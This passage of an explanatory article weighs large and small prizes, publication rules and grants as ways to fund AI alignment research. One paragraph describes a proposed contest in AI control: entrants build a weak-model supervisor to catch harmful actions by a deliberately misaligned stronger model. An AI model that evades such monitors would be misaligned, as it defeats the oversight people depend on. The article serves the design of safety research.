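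The winner might also be the company that needs the money least. Testing a method on the most capable systems requires huge amounts of computing power and often access to unreleased models. When Anthropic listed its shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, a $1 billion prize would have been less than a thousandth of its value. AI companies already have commercial reasons to make their systems follow instructions, so the donor might pay one of them for work it would have done anyway.

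Some people the prize attracts might end up making AI more powerful instead of safer. Colbourn considers this a serious risk of recruiting brilliant people with money, since they may discover that building advanced AI pays even better. The research itself could also make AI more powerful. A method that makes an AI system follow complicated instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to customers, and a company can spend the extra revenue on training a stronger system.

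The $10 million proposal would exclude techniques that companies adopted to improve performance. If a technique improved both safety and performance, the companies could withhold the prize after consulting the judges, because announcing the technique would be too dangerous. An entrant could therefore go unpaid for a major contribution to safety.

A failed contest can also damage the field's reputation. Rethink Priorities warns that a vague or frivolous-looking prize could convince other scientists that alignment research is not serious, which would make later recruitment harder. The donor keeps the money if the prize goes unpaid, but that does not undo the damage.

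### Smaller prizes, publication and grants

Delaney expects alignment to advance through many small improvements and does not think one big prize at the end is the best approach. Smaller prizes could reward narrower results that judges can measure. One of Delaney's examples comes from AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a misaligned system. Entrants would use a weak model to build a supervisor that catches harmful actions by a stronger model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. The supervisor would have to reach a minimum reliability within a fixed computing budget.

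Smaller prizes would provide income sooner and let organisers correct mistakes between contests, but they would cost the donor more. If investments grow by 20 per cent a year, a donor needs about $420 million today to pay $100 million a year for ten years, compared with $160 million for a single $1 billion payment at the end.

Dividing each award among several winners may also discourage bold ideas. NBER's *The Size of the Prize Affected Technology Innovation Competition* describes an experiment by Joshua Graff Zivin and Elizabeth Lyons in which a single prize produced more novel projects than the same money divided among several winners. That contest had 184 participants and up to $15,000 in prize money, so it is weak evidence about a billion-dollar prize. Kudymowa and colleagues also cite evidence that people who win nothing in one contest may put less effort into the next. A donor running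 a series might therefore offer one large award and several smaller ones in each contest.

The donor could require every winner to publish the method before collecting the money. Teams would still keep secrets during a contest, but everyone could use the winning ideas in the next one. Many technology prizes let winners keep their patents, which gives them a commercial reason to improve qualities that the rules did not measure. A patent on a safety method could stop rival AI companies from using it, so a safety prize should pay enough for winners to let everyone use the method for free. Judges would need a way to review dangerous results privately, since publishing them could help people build more capable systems.

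Delaney suggests that annual or conference prizes could exclude work done inside the leading AI companies, because outside researchers have more reason to care about the money. The same rule would keep a large donor from paying companies for work they already had reason to do. But it would exclude many of the people with the most relevant experience, and a university team might still depend on a company for access to its models. The donor could help outsiders compete by paying for computing power in advance.

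Grants would address the income problem more directly. Colbourn proposes inviting exceptional people to work on alignment for a year, perhaps for $5 million each, and mentions adding another $5 million for anyone who solves a well-specified part of the problem. Yudkowsky objects that people who excel in fields with quick, clear feedback may do poorly in alignment, and that funders cannot tell good alignment work from bad. Colbourn replies that someone should test this, and suggests starting with a two-week retreat and extending the offer to people who show real interest. A retreat would cost far less than a year's fellowship or a grand prize, and would show whether such people wanted to continue.

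With these changes, a contest could more plausibly attract useful newcomers, pay them in time and limit the harm, but the changes would not help judges recognise a complete solution. A donor could offer substantial prizes for parts of the problem now, but cannot yet write reliable terms for a final $1 billion award.
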